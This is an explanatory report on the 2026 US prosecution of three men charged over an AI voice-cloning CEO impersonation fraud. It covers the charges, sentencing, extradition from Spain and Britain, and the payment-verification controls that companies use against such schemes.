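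The charge also looks weaker against Hazan and Sheetrit than against Soall, since prosecutors don't publicly describe either of them as impersonating anyone. Either man could still be convicted without having done so. Under section 2 of title 18, a person who knowingly helps someone else commit a federal crime is guilty of it too. The Department of Justice cited that section alongside the identity theft statute in an unrelated cheque theft case. A member of a conspiracy can also be liable for crimes that other members commit to further it, if he could reasonably have foreseen them. Anyone who knowingly joined a plan to impersonate chief executives could foresee the use of their names. But a jury that acquitted Hazan of the fraud conspiracy would probably have to acquit him of identity theft too.

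The trial judge will have to explain the law to the jury carefully. The judge in Omotayo's trial told jurors they could convict if the name had "a purpose, role, or effect" in the crime, and the appeal court held that this was plainly wrong after *Dubin*. Abramowitz and Sack report that appeals courts elsewhere disagree about whether a judge must always mention the crux requirement. A Manhattan judge would be wise to mention it, because leaving it out would give the defendants an obvious ground of appeal.

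### A British company's money in a New York court

American courts presume that Congress legislates only for the United States unless it clearly says otherwise, and the Second Circuit has held that the wire fraud statute does not reach purely foreign conduct. But foreigners abroad can still commit wire fraud in the United States. Under *Bascuñán v. Elsaca* (2019), the case is domestic if the defendant used American mail or wires to further the scheme and that use was a core component of it. The court applied this test in *United States v. Napout* (2020) to South American football officials who had taken bribes, and upheld their convictions because American wires had been integral to paying the bribes.

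Five of the six companies on the prosecutors' list have their headquarters in the United States, and tricking their employees into wiring money from American accounts would easily satisfy the test. The answer is less clear for the British financial technology company, which allegedly lost $11.6 million. If it sent dollars to one of the group's American accounts, that wire was central to the theft. But if it sent pounds from London to Spain without using an American bank, its loss alone would probably not support a wire fraud conviction in New York.

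That may not matter much, because the indictment has only one wire fraud count, which prosecutors can prove with a communication to an American victim. They could then present the British theft as part of the same scheme. Many international dollar payments also pass through banks in New York, which would give prosecutors another argument. Defence lawyers could respond that a brief stop at an intermediary bank was incidental.

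The laundering statute explicitly covers some conduct abroad. For defendants who aren't American citizens, part of the conduct must take place in the United States, and the transaction or series of transactions must exceed $10,000. Moving stolen money out of an American account would qualify, but buying cryptocurrency in Slovakia with money already held there might not. Which transactions prosecutors choose therefore matters more for these counts.

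The case must also have a connection with the Southern District of New York, which covers Manhattan, the Bronx and six counties to the north. Prosecutors can bring a wire fraud case in any district that a relevant communication was sent from, through or into. They can bring a conspiracy case in any district where a member did something to further the plan. The clearest link in the public reports is the attempt to defraud the New York investment firm, assuming the employee was in the district. The attempt counts even though the firm kept its money. Prosecutors need to prove this connection only on the balance of probabilities, not beyond reasonable doubt.

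### From 104 years to a likely sentence

Greig reports that each man faces up to 104 years in prison, while ABC News gives a maximum of 20. Greig added up the maximum sentences for all seven counts, five at 20 years and two at two years. Twenty years is the maximum for any one of the five more serious counts. A defendant would get 104 years only if a judge imposed every maximum and made him serve them one after another, which is very unlikely. In announcing an unrelated laundering case, the Department of Justice said it gave the maximum "for informational purposes only".

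Judges start from the federal sentencing guidelines, which assign points, called levels, to the facts of a crime. Wire fraud starts at level 7. Under the loss table in force during the alleged conspiracy, a loss above $65 million and up to $150 million adds 24 levels. For someone with little or no criminal record, this raises the recommended sentence from at most six months to between nine and just over 11 years. The loss would add the same number of levels without the British company's share, because the total would still be about $117 million.

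A fraud with ten or more victims adds two more levels. Using sophisticated means or operating largely from abroad also adds two, but only once even if both apply. AI could count as a sophisticated means, so proving that the group cloned voices might not add any levels if the fraud was already run largely from abroad. A conviction under section 1956 adds another two. The total is roughly level 37, for which the guidelines recommend about 17 and a half to 22 years. An early guilty plea could take off three levels and lower the range to about 12 and a half to 15 and a half years.

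The calculation could differ for each man. A judge should count only losses that resulted from what a defendant agreed to do and that he could foresee, so someone who joined late might be responsible for much less than $129 million. Hazan's 2008 conviction may be too old to count towards his criminal history, depending on how long he spent in prison. The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, has also proposed adjusting the table's dollar thresholds for inflation. A judge normally uses the edition of the guidelines in force at sentencing, unless it is harsher than the one in force at the time of the crime.

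The guidelines have been advisory since 2005, and judges often go below them in large frauds because the loss table gives so much weight to the dollar amount. Judges also usually let sentences for related counts run at the same time. In a much larger medical billing fraud, a judge imposed 12 years and ordered $337 million in restitution, but the Second Circuit vacated both in August 2025 because the judge had made errors in reaching them, according to The Federal Docket's *United States v. James (2d Cir. August 2025)* (2025).

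Identity theft is an exception to this leniency. Each count carries exactly two years, which the defendant must serve after any sentence for the fraud or laundering. Congress also forbade judges to shorten the other sentence to compensate for those two years. Without these rules, a judge could let the two years run alongside a longer fraud sentence, and the extra charge would add no prison time. But the two identity theft terms can run alongside each other, so a conviction on both adds at least two years and at most four. Omotayo received 48 months for fraud and laundering and another 24 for identity theft before he won his appeal.

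These fixed terms give prosecutors something to bargain with. The Second Circuit notes that in Omotayo's case, the government dropped the identity theft charges against three co-defendants after they agreed to plead guilty to another charge. A fourth pleaded guilty to two identity theft counts, testified for the government and spent less than a day in custody. This was possible because a judge can go below the mandatory minimum at the prosecutors' request when a defendant has cooperated. If one of the three men in the Soall case can identify the people who controlled the foreign accounts, he may be able to make a similar deal.

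### Proposed penalties for AI-assisted fraud

In November 2025 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would raise the maximum penalties for fraud and money laundering committed with AI. To seek the higher penalty, prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant used AI, which the present charges do not require.

A new law could not increase the punishment for the alleged conduct if Congress passed it after that conduct ended. The Constitution prohibits ex post facto laws, including those that increase the penalty for a crime after someone has committed it. A conspiracy that continues after a new law takes effect can sometimes fall under the law's higher penalty, but prosecutors say this one ended in February 2026.

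## The arrests in Spain and Britain and the extradition requests

No trial can begin until at least one of the three men reaches New York. Spanish authorities arrested Soall on 17 June 2026 and Hazan on 5 August, and British authorities arrested Sheetrit on 7 September. The US Department of Justice said all three extradition requests were pending when prosecutors unsealed the indictment on 5 November. By early December, no one had reported a hearing, a bail decision, consent to extradition or a ruling in any of the three cases. Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers* adds only that one of the men, who must be Sheetrit, faces extradition from London.

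Arrests in Spain and Britain probably made the prosecutors' job easier. The United States has no extradition treaty with the United Arab Emirates, where Sheetrit spent part of his time. Israel extradites citizens who live there only after the requesting country promises that they can serve any prison sentence in Israel. Spain and Britain don't ask for that promise for Israelis.

### The defendants' responses

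Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately answer a request for comment from the Associated Press, whose story ABC News published on the evening of the announcement. It was not clear whether Hazan had a lawyer. No later response from Soall or Hazan has been reported.

Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges, according to *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026), an article on a British technology consultancy's website. Heaton doesn't name or quote the lawyers, or say where the denial came from or which parts of the prosecutors' account Sheetrit disputes. This second-hand report is quite likely to be accurate, since most defendants deny the charges at this stage.

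### How Britain decides a request from the United States

In England and Wales, a district judge at Westminster Magistrates' Court in London hears every extradition case first. The Extradition Act 2003 sets out the questions the judge must answer, which do not include whether the person is guilty. Britain has exempted the United States from the requirement to produce enough evidence for a trial, so American prosecutors need only supply information that would justify an arrest warrant. Sheetrit's denial would therefore not help him much at this hearing.

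The judge first checks that the papers are complete and that the police have arrested the right person. The next question is whether the alleged conduct amounts to an extradition offence, which includes the test of dual criminality. If it does, the judge considers a short list of bars. Extradition must not go ahead if:

- a court has already tried the person for the same crime;
- the real purpose is to punish him for his race, religion, nationality, sex, sexual orientation or political opinions, or his trial would suffer because of them;
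- so much time has passed that sending him would be unjust or oppressive;
- it would conflict with an international convention on hostage-taking;
- the interests of justice favour a trial in Britain, a rule known as the forum bar.

Sheetrit has a weak argument based on delay, because the alleged conspiracy ended only seven months before his arrest. Even if no bar applies, the judge must refuse extradition if it would breach the person's human rights, or if his physical or mental health would make it unjust or oppressive. Defence lawyers often argue at this stage about conditions in American jails.

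If the judge finds no obstacle, the case goes to the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for extradition, who normally has two months to decide and very little discretion. The Home Secretary mainly considers whether the person could face the death penalty, which isn't possible on these charges, and whether the United States will respect the rule of speciality. Under that rule, the receiving country may try a person only for the offences he was extradited for, unless the country that sent him agrees to others.

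Sheetrit could then ask the High Court for permission to appeal, within 14 days of learning of the extradition order. He could appeal further, to the Supreme Court, only on a point of law of general public importance. After the last appeal fails, Britain normally has 28 days to hand him over, though the European Court of Human Rights can ask it to wait. He could also avoid most of this process by consenting to extradition. The judge would then send his case straight to the Home Secretary, and he could not withdraw his consent.

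### Whether Sheetrit could ask for a British trial

The forum bar applies only if a substantial part of what the defendant allegedly did took place in the United Kingdom. The judge then weighs matters such as where most of the harm occurred, what the victims want, where the evidence is, how strong the defendant's ties to Britain are and whether one court could try all the accused together. A British prosecutor can also end the forum argument by certifying that they have formally decided, on certain grounds, not to bring charges in Britain.

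In 2018 the High Court used the forum bar to block the extradition of Stuart Scott, a former HSBC currency trader, to New York on wire fraud charges. Scott lived in Britain and worked in London, and the client he had allegedly cheated was a Scottish oil company.

Sheetrit's position looks much weaker. Prosecutors list a British company as the largest single victim, which is a point in his favour, but the other five companies on their list are American, and the two other defendants are due to stand trial in New York. No report says what Sheetrit was doing in Britain or how long he had been there. Unless his lawyers can show that he did a good part of the alleged laundering from Britain, the argument fails before the judge weighs these points.

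### How Spain decides

In Spain the government acts on an extradition request both before and after the court does. The cabinet first decides whether the request may go to the National Court in Madrid, which handles all extraditions. An investigating judge there asks the person whether he consents to extradition. If he refuses, a panel of judges holds a hearing with the prosecutor and the defence. The losing side can appeal to the full criminal chamber of the same court, and the defendant can then complain to the Constitutional Court that the decision violated his basic rights.

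A refusal by the National Court is final and binds the government, but if the court approves extradition, the cabinet can still decline to surrender the person for reasons such as national security or the lack of reciprocal treatment.

In another American extradition case this year, Spanish police arrested James "Fergie" Chambers Jr., an American heir and pro-Palestinian activist, in Ibiza on 10 July 2026. The United States accuses him of money laundering and possibly of financing Hamas. His lawyers deny the accusations and say the money went to a Tunisian football team and Palestinian hospitals, according to laSexta's *La Audiencia Nacional mantiene en prisión al filántropo Chambers Jr* (2026).

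The Algemeiner's *Spain Allows US Extradition Case Against Anti-Israel Donor to Proceed* (2026) appeared on 22 September, and its headline probably refers to the cabinet's first decision. Six days later Chambers told the National Court that he opposed extradition, Morales (2026) reports in *El filántropo propalestino 'Fergie' Chambers se opone a ser extraditado*. In October the court kept him in prison because it thought he might flee. El Plural's *La Audiencia Nacional estudiará la extradición del activista propalestino Fergie Chambers* (2026) gave 13 November as the date of the main hearing. A few days before that date, the Spanish prosecutor supported extradition, according to El Español's *El fiscal apoya entregar a EEUU al hijo de la décima fortuna* (2026).

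The defence said it had found 12 substantial alterations in the translation of the American documents. A week after the scheduled hearing, the court released Chambers from prison because of translation errors, according to El Español's *España pone en libertad al hijo de la décima fortuna de EEUU* (2026). He had to surrender his passport, give the court an address and stay in Spain.

Soall and Hazan could look for similar mistakes in their own extradition papers. But a person released from prison can still be extradited, and the requesting country can often correct a bad translation. The Chambers case is also an imperfect guide because of its politics, since nobody has suggested that the Soall prosecution has a political motive.

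### Whether nationality protects Soall

If Soall is a Spanish citizen, he can argue, as Hazan cannot, that Spain's 1985 extradition law bars the country from extraditing its own nationals. Press reports conflict on his citizenship, but the court would settle the point from official records. Under the law, it must consider his nationality on the day it decides and disregard any citizenship acquired to escape extradition.

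Even if Soall is a Spanish citizen, Spain could send him to New York, though it could also lawfully refuse. Treaties take precedence over ordinary Spanish statutes, and the extradition treaty that Spain and the United States signed in 1970, and have since amended, is more flexible than the 1985 law. It allows each country to extradite its own nationals but does not require it to.

If Spain refused to extradite Soall for that reason, the United States could ask it to pass the case to Spanish prosecutors. He might then stand trial in Madrid for a fraud on companies in Missouri and Florida, with much of the evidence coming from the FBI. British citizenship would not give him this protection in Spain.

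### Dual criminality

Dual criminality means that a country extradites a person only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. Judges compare the conduct rather than the name of the offence, so extradition is not barred just because Britain and Spain have no crime called "wire fraud". The American offence also requires an interstate or international communication, but a foreign judge can ignore that requirement because it exists mainly to give federal courts jurisdiction.

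The remaining conduct is lying to get money, a crime almost everywhere. In Britain it is fraud by false representation, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, and in Spain it is *estafa*, punishable by up to eight years when the sum exceeds €250,000. Both countries also punish money laundering, partly because international agreements require them to. These maximum sentences are well above the threshold of about a year in the two extradition treaties.

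The use of AI matters no more to this test than to the wire fraud charge, and difficulty translating "super intelligence" would be unlikely to cause the request to fail.

Dual criminality sometimes matters in business cases. In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that Britain could not extradite Ian Norris, a former chief executive, to the United States on a charge of price-fixing, because price-fixing alone had not been a crime in Britain at the time. Britain still extradited him in 2010 on charges of obstructing justice. Courts apply the test to each charge separately, so a defendant can block extradition on one charge and still be extradited on another.

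Aggravated identity theft is the easiest charge to challenge, since it has no exact counterpart in either country. A British judge could treat the use of a real executive's name as part of the fraud. Spain has a separate crime of usurping someone's civil status, but its courts have generally required more than borrowing a name for a single purpose, so Spanish judges would probably also have to rely on fraud (*estafa*). If the judges refused extradition on the two identity theft counts but allowed it on the rest, the rule of speciality would stop the Manhattan court from trying Soall or Hazan on those two counts, which carry the only fixed prison terms in the case.

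The defence in the Chambers case has argued something related, that the altered translations could affect how Spanish law classifies the alleged offences, according to Público's *La Audiencia Nacional examina la extradición de Chambers y sus denuncias* (2026). This could matter when a few words about a payment's purpose determine whether it was criminal or lawful. It is hard to see which words in an account of a fake chief executive would make a similar difference.

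### How long extradition may take

About 18 weeks passed between Chambers's arrest and his scheduled hearing. At the same pace, Soall's hearing would have fallen around 21 October and Hazan's around 9 December. Extradition can come long after a hearing, however, so the requests could still have been pending on 5 November, as prosecutors said, even if a Spanish court had already ruled on Soall and he had appealed.

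Completed cases are a better guide to the whole process. Joseph O'Connor, a British hacker who helped hijack celebrities' Twitter accounts in 2020, is perhaps the closest match for Soall, because Spanish police arrested him on the same stretch of coast and Spain sent him to the same New York court. The British examples are Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom American prosecutors accused of contributing to a sudden stock market crash, and Mike Lynch, a software entrepreneur accused of deceiving the buyer of his company.

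| Person | From | Arrest | Extradition | Time taken | Same interval in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| O'Connor | Spain | July 2021 | April 2023 | 21 months | Soall, March 2028; Hazan, May 2028 |
| Sarao | Britain | April 2015 | November 2016 | 19 months | Sheetrit, spring 2028 |
| Lynch | Britain | February 2020 | May 2023 | 39 months | Sheetrit, December 2029 |

Lynch could afford to fight extradition at every stage, and he lost on several points, including the forum bar. The time his case took is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, though a few people have delayed extradition for longer. Britain has also extradited a fraud defendant, Habeeb Audu, to the Manhattan court, so both sides have handled this kind of request before.

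A more recent Spanish comparison is Saul Shalev, the defendant in the Connecticut case, who was arrested in September 2025. There seem to be no reports of his extradition since then. If he is still in Spain, he has been waiting for almost 15 months.

A reasonable guess is that any of the three who fights extradition will reach New York in 2028, and that one who consents could arrive in the first half of 2027. Consenting can make sense for someone who expects to lose, because whoever arrives early has the first chance to offer prosecutors his cooperation, which is most valuable before the others have offered theirs. Waiting in a Spanish prison isn't entirely wasted, though, since American authorities normally count time in a foreign jail towards a later sentence if the person was there only because of the American request.

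### Arrival in New York

American officers would escort each man on the flight and take him before a federal magistrate judge, usually within a day of landing. The judge would tell him the charges, appoint a lawyer if he couldn't afford one and decide whether to hold him until trial. Bail is unlikely for a foreigner who has just lost an extradition fight and has no home in the United States. He would then enter a plea, nearly always not guilty at this stage.

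The Speedy Trial Act nominally requires a trial within 70 days of that first appearance. The judge would almost certainly allow more time, because defence lawyers need months to go through the evidence in a fraud with victims and bank accounts in several countries. A plea bargain can be much quicker. O'Connor pleaded guilty 13 days after his extradition and received a five-year sentence the following month.

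The three men may well arrive a year or more apart. Federal rules do not let a trial start without the defendant, unlike in France, where a court could sentence Gilbert Chikli while he was in Israel. Prosecutors would probably prefer to try all three together, so that employees from the victim companies have to testify only once. The Speedy Trial Act allows a reasonable delay for a co-defendant who isn't ready, but the longer Sheetrit fought extradition in London, the harder it would be to justify keeping Soall in a Brooklyn jail to wait for him. The judge could then order separate trials, and the last defendant to arrive would have read the testimony from the first trial.

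## What people said about checking payments after the indictment

Within days of the announcement on 5 November 2026, officials and commentators began advising companies on how to handle secret payment requests that appear to come from an executive. They disagreed mainly about whether to rely on employees to recognise the fraud or on a separate safeguard that would stop the payment even if the employee believed the story.

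### Warnings from prosecutors, the FBI and the banks

US Attorney Jamie McDonald and James Barnacle, head of the FBI's New York field office, announced the charges. In the US Department of Justice release, McDonald praised AI's potential but warned that some people "seek to use this emerging technology to pursue criminal goals".

The FBI had given a similar warning in April in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The bureau wrote that AI-made content was becoming harder to detect and easier to produce. It described criminals using chatbots to write official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name, and using cloned voices to request wire payments.

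Both are warnings about a tool. An accounts clerk who takes them seriously still has to decide what to do when the voice sounds right, and listening more carefully is unlikely to help much if fakes are hard to detect.

British banks wanted other industries to do more to prevent fraud. On 26 November, Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reported new figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Ruth Ray, UK Finance's managing director of economic crime, said that the financial sector "cannot tackle this threat alone". UK Finance wanted the communications regulator, Ofcom, to impose stricter duties on high-risk advertising platforms, and it wanted online marketplaces to verify sellers. Technology and telephone companies might also have to help pay for fraud prevention.

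Ray was talking about payment fraud in general. The proposals on adverts and marketplaces would not have affected the alleged Soall scheme, which used neither. Telephone networks are more relevant. Frauds that began there accounted for 16% of the cases UK Finance recorded but 33% of the money lost, so they tend to involve larger losses. But the false chief executive first contacted the New York investment firm's employee through an electronic signature service, according to Brinsa's blog post, and no telephone company could have blocked that.

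### Recognising the story

Martin Shelton gave more practical advice on 11 November in *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs*, an issue of the Freedom of the Press Foundation's weekly security newsletter. The foundation is an American nonprofit that trains journalists in digital security. Shelton called pressure to act quickly and quietly "huge red flags". He told readers to ask whether a request matches the way their organisation normally works, and whether someone senior would normally contact them at all.

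This advice is useful because it doesn't depend on judging whether a voice is real. Voice-cloning software will keep improving, but a thief who uses this story still has to ask for money and keep the employee from telling anyone. The warning signs also appeared in the first message, before any call. It is very strange for a clerk at a hospital system to be asked to pay for a secret acquisition run by a foreign lawyer.

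It would seem less strange at an investment firm. Noticing a red flag also helps only if the employee acts on it, and the Arup employee did not. Shelton's advice would work better in a company that names someone staff may always ask about a payment, whatever they have signed.

Thieves can also use a story without the red flags, like the invoice fraud alleged in the Netanya case. Staff who had learned to look only for secret deals would miss this kind of fraud. *Why invoice fraud remains a business risk as payments go digital* (Salvador, 2026) puts British losses to invoice and mandate scams at £41.3 million in 2025.

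### Rules that do not depend on the voice

The opposing view is that a company can't expect its staff to recognize a fake voice, so its payment rules must stop the fraud. The listening experiments support this, because people missed many clones even when listening for them. The title of Brinsa's post, *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, suggests the same view, since a fake voice can't take money until an employee sends it.

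The SEC made the most authoritative version of the argument before this case. After investigating nine defrauded companies in 2018, it charged none of them, but it reminded public companies that the law requires them to keep adequate controls over payments, and told them to take this kind of fraud into account when designing those controls. That makes the company responsible for prevention, which seems right because the company, unlike a clerk, can change its rules.

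Insurers also have a financial reason to favor callback checks. Some policies cover this kind of fraud only if an employee first confirmed the request by calling back, and many cap the payout far below the limit for ordinary theft. The callback requirement encourages companies to adopt the check, but it can also leave a company with no coverage for the loss if a persuasive caller talks one employee into skipping it.

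Large British companies can't count on their banks to reimburse them either. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse eligible individuals, very small businesses and charities tricked into making a domestic transfer, normally up to £85,000. Banks repaid 88% of the losses covered by the scheme in its first year, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The British financial technology company on the prosecutors' list allegedly lost $11.6 million, or about £9 million. None of the receiving accounts that prosecutors describe was in Britain, and even if the company had qualified, the maximum would have covered less than 1% of its alleged loss.

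### Ringing the real chief executive

A call-back check would probably have ended the alleged fraud before the employee spoke to the lawyer, because the real chief executive would have said there was no deal. Which?, the British consumer organisation, similarly advises the public to verify claims through trusted contact details.

The phone number used to check a payment has to come from the company's own directory. A number in the suspicious email reaches the thieves, and one in the call history may too. An incoming call that displays the chief executive's real number proves little, because callers can falsify the number displayed.

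An impostor's easiest defence is to stop the employee from calling to check. The alleged "Lawyer Call" script seems to have had this purpose, and embarrassment can also discourage employees from calling. A company can address both by making the call compulsory above a certain amount, because it is easier to tell the chief executive "I have to ring you about every payment over $50,000" than to suggest that he might be somebody else. The payment also has to wait if the chief executive doesn't answer, since a thief can say in advance that he is about to board a plane.

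A more determined thief could take over the chief executive's real number through a SIM swap, by persuading the phone company to move it to a SIM card the thief controls. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, compared with 24,768 about business email compromise, so they seem fairly rare. But a thief hoping for $5 million could find one worth the effort. Calling the chief executive's assistant or desk phone as well would make the fraud much harder.

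### Code words

A code word lets an employee check a caller's identity without making a second call. The chief executive and the finance staff agree on a word in advance, and anyone who rings to ask for money has to give it. The FBI suggested code words to families in December 2024 as a defence against cloned voices.

A code word suits a family better than a company. A word that 40 people in a finance department know is hard to keep secret, and somebody will eventually put it in an email. A caller can claim to have forgotten it, leaving a junior employee to decide whether to refuse the boss. The caller can also ask the employee to say the word first to prove their identity, then use it on the next target in the same company.

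The code word would have worked against the alleged calls from false chief executives if the employee insisted on it. It would not have helped if the request came only in writing and the employee then called the lawyer, which may be what happened at the New York firm. A company could also require the code word in written requests, but a thief who was reading its email might already know it.

### Finding the lawyer's number

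An employee who looked up the law firm and called its switchboard would have interrupted the alleged scheme at its second stage, when the fake chief executive passed the employee to the fake lawyer. Employees can make this check without help from anyone else at their company, so it is useful to someone afraid of bothering the boss.

A lawyer's answer may be less clear than the chief executive's, because lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and a real one might refuse to say whether the firm is working on an acquisition. The employee should ask a narrower question, such as "Did you phone me this morning?", which a lawyer can usually answer without revealing anything about a client.

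Thieves could defeat this check by inventing a law firm, building a website for it and having an accomplice answer the phone. But an invented firm would lack the reputation of a famous one, which was presumably why the group allegedly used real firms. Thieves could also copy a real firm's website at a slightly different address and hope that the employee finds the copy first.

Some victims don't call their lawyers before paying, even when they know them. In August 2025, the FBI took up the case of home buyers who had wired more than $449,000 after an email from someone imitating their attorneys. The real attorneys tried to contact the receiving bank, without success. The money was still in the account when the FBI asked the bank to freeze it, but calling the attorneys' office before paying would have been a better way to learn that the email was false.

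Law firms have a stake in this because thieves are using their reputations to gain victims' trust. A firm can't stop a stranger from using a partner's name on the phone, but it can tell its receptionists what to do when an accountant calls about a deal nobody there recognises. One such call could reveal the impersonation in time for the firm to warn others.

### A second person outside the conversation

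Dual approval takes place just before a payment is sent. A thief can try to deceive the second approver too, as happened at Medidata, or rely on the employee he has already deceived to persuade them. An employee who sincerely believes that the chief executive has cleared the payment can be quite convincing to a colleague.

The second approver therefore needs to do more than approve, for example by making the call-back with a number from the company's directory. The thief must then deceive someone he may never have spoken to. Companies can also ask their banks to require the second approval, so that a single login cannot release a large wire.

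The best evidence in the case for an outside check is the October 2024 attempt that the New York firm's operations department stopped. But prosecutors chose which attempt to describe, and a failed one makes a good story. Reports also don't explain why the operations staff stopped the payment. They may have suspected fraud, or the payment may simply have lacked a form. Nobody outside the investigation knows how many fraudulent payments passed through similar departments at the companies that did lose money, so this one example can't show whether such checks stop one fraudulent payment in ten or nine in ten.

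An unrelated case in the FBI's report gives the idea a little more support. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon fell for a business email compromise and sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank had already frozen the account because of an earlier victim's complaint, so it asked the bank in Oregon to confirm the instructions. The Oregon bank found they were false and recalled the wire. This check didn't require anyone at the receiving bank to spot a false email. But the city was lucky that the thieves had reused an account, and a group with accounts in nine countries would have less need to do that.

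### Waiting before the first payment

Some companies hold the first payment to any new account for a day or more. In the alleged scheme the account would normally have been new to the victim, so the hold would have applied to nearly every payment, whether or not anyone had cloned a voice. It also reduces the launderers' main advantage, which is speed. A company that stops a payment during the hold doesn't have to recover the money later. Banks froze 58% of the money that the FBI's recovery team pursued in 2025, down from 66% the year before.

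A delay helps only if people use it to check the payment. Nobody at Medidata noticed the theft for two days, so a 24-hour hold without a call would probably only have postponed the transfer.

Thieves could get around the hold by starting a day earlier, or by requesting a small payment first so that the account is no longer new when they request a large one. A company can counter the second tactic by applying the hold to the first large payment to an account. The person posing as the chief executive might also ask for an exception, so the employee he is talking to should not be able to grant one.

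Banks could delay payments themselves. Since October 2024, British law has allowed them to hold a suspicious domestic payment for up to four working days while they investigate. That power does not cover payments sent abroad, which the alleged scheme's foreign victims would mostly have been making.

### Detection software and verified callers

Supporters of a technical solution argue that people need help from machines. A statement that UK Finance (2026) published with its annual figures called for an "equally technology-led" response to criminals who use AI, with more data sharing and a move to "real-time prevention". This response covers many signs of fraud besides an artificial voice, such as a payment that doesn't fit a customer's habits.

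A voice detector could help only with the chief executive's call. Even there, false alarms make detectors hard to use on ordinary business calls, and the thief could avoid the detector by ringing the employee's personal mobile. The lawyer is the bigger problem, because if Soall played that part in his own voice, as the evidence about the script suggests, even a perfect detector would have reported a human speaker. That might have reassured an employee who was already uneasy.

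The FBI's report describes some signs that people can look for without software. In fake job interviews on video, for example, the applicant's lips may not match the words, or a cough may be audible but not visible. These signs are worth knowing, but they don't help on the telephone, and better deepfake software will probably eliminate them.

Verifying who is on the call seems more promising than analysing the sound. A company can set its meeting system to require staff to sign in and to label everyone else as a guest. Someone impersonating the chief executive would then be labelled a guest, however convincing his face was. He could avoid this by stealing the chief executive's password, or by saying that the deal is too sensitive for the company's system and moving the conversation to WhatsApp. A rule against requesting payments outside company systems would make that move suspicious in itself.

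Telephone verification offers less protection. American phone companies already attach digital signatures to many calls to show that the caller is entitled to use the displayed number. The signature doesn't identify the person speaking, so an impersonator can pass the check by calling from a genuine number that the recipient doesn't recognize.

### When the deal really is secret

Checks like these take time, and some real transactions are both secret and urgent. Bosses sometimes rush their employees, despite the banks' advice, published by UK Finance, that only "criminals will try to rush or panic you". Listed companies have legal reasons to restrict news of an acquisition, because people who learn of it early can trade on it. Medidata's employee had reason to believe the forged email, because the company really was considering an acquisition.

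This is a fair objection to treating secrecy as proof of fraud, but a much weaker one to calling back. The chief executive already knows about the deal, so calling him reveals nothing and takes perhaps ten minutes of his time. A second approver can confirm that a payment is genuine without learning the name of the company being bought. If even that would reveal too much, the board can name in advance the two or three people who may handle secret transactions, which gives any other clerk a simple reason to refuse.

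Real acquisitions are also seldom as sudden as the fraudulent ones. They involve months of work by other people before anyone asks an accounts clerk to wire $5 million. The lawyers for both sides usually agree on a list of payments and accounts before closing, and careful firms confirm the bank details by telephone.

The objection is stronger against a fixed delay, because a late payment can sometimes breach a contract. Investment firms also make large, legitimate payments to new accounts more often than a pet food company does, so a quick check by a separate department makes more sense for them than an automatic two-day hold. Any of these rules will annoy some suppliers, and the chief executive has to follow them too. If he gets impatient with the first employee who calls him back to check a payment, other employees may not call.

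### The FBI's loss figures

Whether payment checks are worth the time depends partly on how common the fraud is. The FBI's closest category is business email compromise, and the figures for that category have stayed within a fairly narrow range for three years.

| Category | Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Business email compromise | 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion |
| Business email compromise | 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion |
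| Business email compromise | 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| Part of the 2025 total that victims linked to AI | 2025 | 135 | $30.3 million |

Losses rose by about 10% in 2025. The average complaint was for roughly $123,000, far below the millions that the companies on the prosecutors' list allegedly lost. The category is much wider than executive impersonation and includes false invoices and emails that trick home buyers into sending their deposit to the wrong account. People aged 60 or over reported almost a fifth of the losses.

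The last row of the table is new because, as Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) notes, the FBI had never before included a section on AI in the report. Victims linked AI to about 1% of the money lost to business email compromise. That figure covers both chatbot-written emails and cloned voices, so the share for voices alone must be smaller, unless no victim reported a chatbot.

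The true share is almost certainly higher, because an employee who believes a cloned voice has no reason to mention AI in a complaint. The FBI says many victims of investment scams likewise don't realise how far AI may be involved. The indictment also suggests a higher share. If the $129 million left the victims' accounts at a steady rate over 20 months, about $77 million went in 2025, more than twice the FBI's total for AI-related business email compromise reported that year.

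The comparison is rough because some victims were outside the United States, others may have gone to the police or an FBI field office without filing a complaint at IC3, and the thefts may have been concentrated in 2024 or early 2026. Prosecutors also don't allege that every theft required a cloned voice.

The argument for payment rules would hold even if the FBI's figure for AI losses were far too low. If the true figure were ten times as large, a perfect AI detector would address about a tenth of the losses, while a call-back could have stopped thefts across the whole category. That could change if cloned calls became the usual method, but one year of data is not enough to show a trend.

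### The British figures and the £9 million loss

UK Finance's numbers are much smaller, partly because it divides the crime differently. It treats CEO fraud, invoice fraud and two kinds of impersonation as separate categories of authorised push payment fraud, in which the criminal deceives an account holder into sending the money. Authorised push payment fraud cost £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, Business Quarter reported. Investment, purchase and advance fee scams accounted for £226 million of that, which leaves £90 million for CEO fraud, romance scams, invoice fraud and all other impersonation combined.

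One British company's alleged loss of about £9 million is almost a third of the £28 million that businesses and other organisations lost to invoice and mandate scams in all of 2025, according to the figures Salvador gives. It is about an eighth of the £75.6 million that businesses lost to every kind of authorised fraud that year, according to UK Finance.

The 2026 figures may not include the loss. Prosecutors say the conspiracy ended in February 2026, so the half-year could include only thefts from its last two months, and the company may have paid in 2024 or 2025.

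The loss may be missing from the earlier figures too. UK Finance collects its data from member firms, which report on the accounts they hold. A financial technology company could easily have paid from an account abroad, or from one at a firm that isn't a member. UK Finance's statistics, unlike the reimbursement scheme, include larger companies and international payments, so the company's size and the foreign destination don't explain an omission. A later recovery doesn't explain it either, because UK Finance counts the gross loss.

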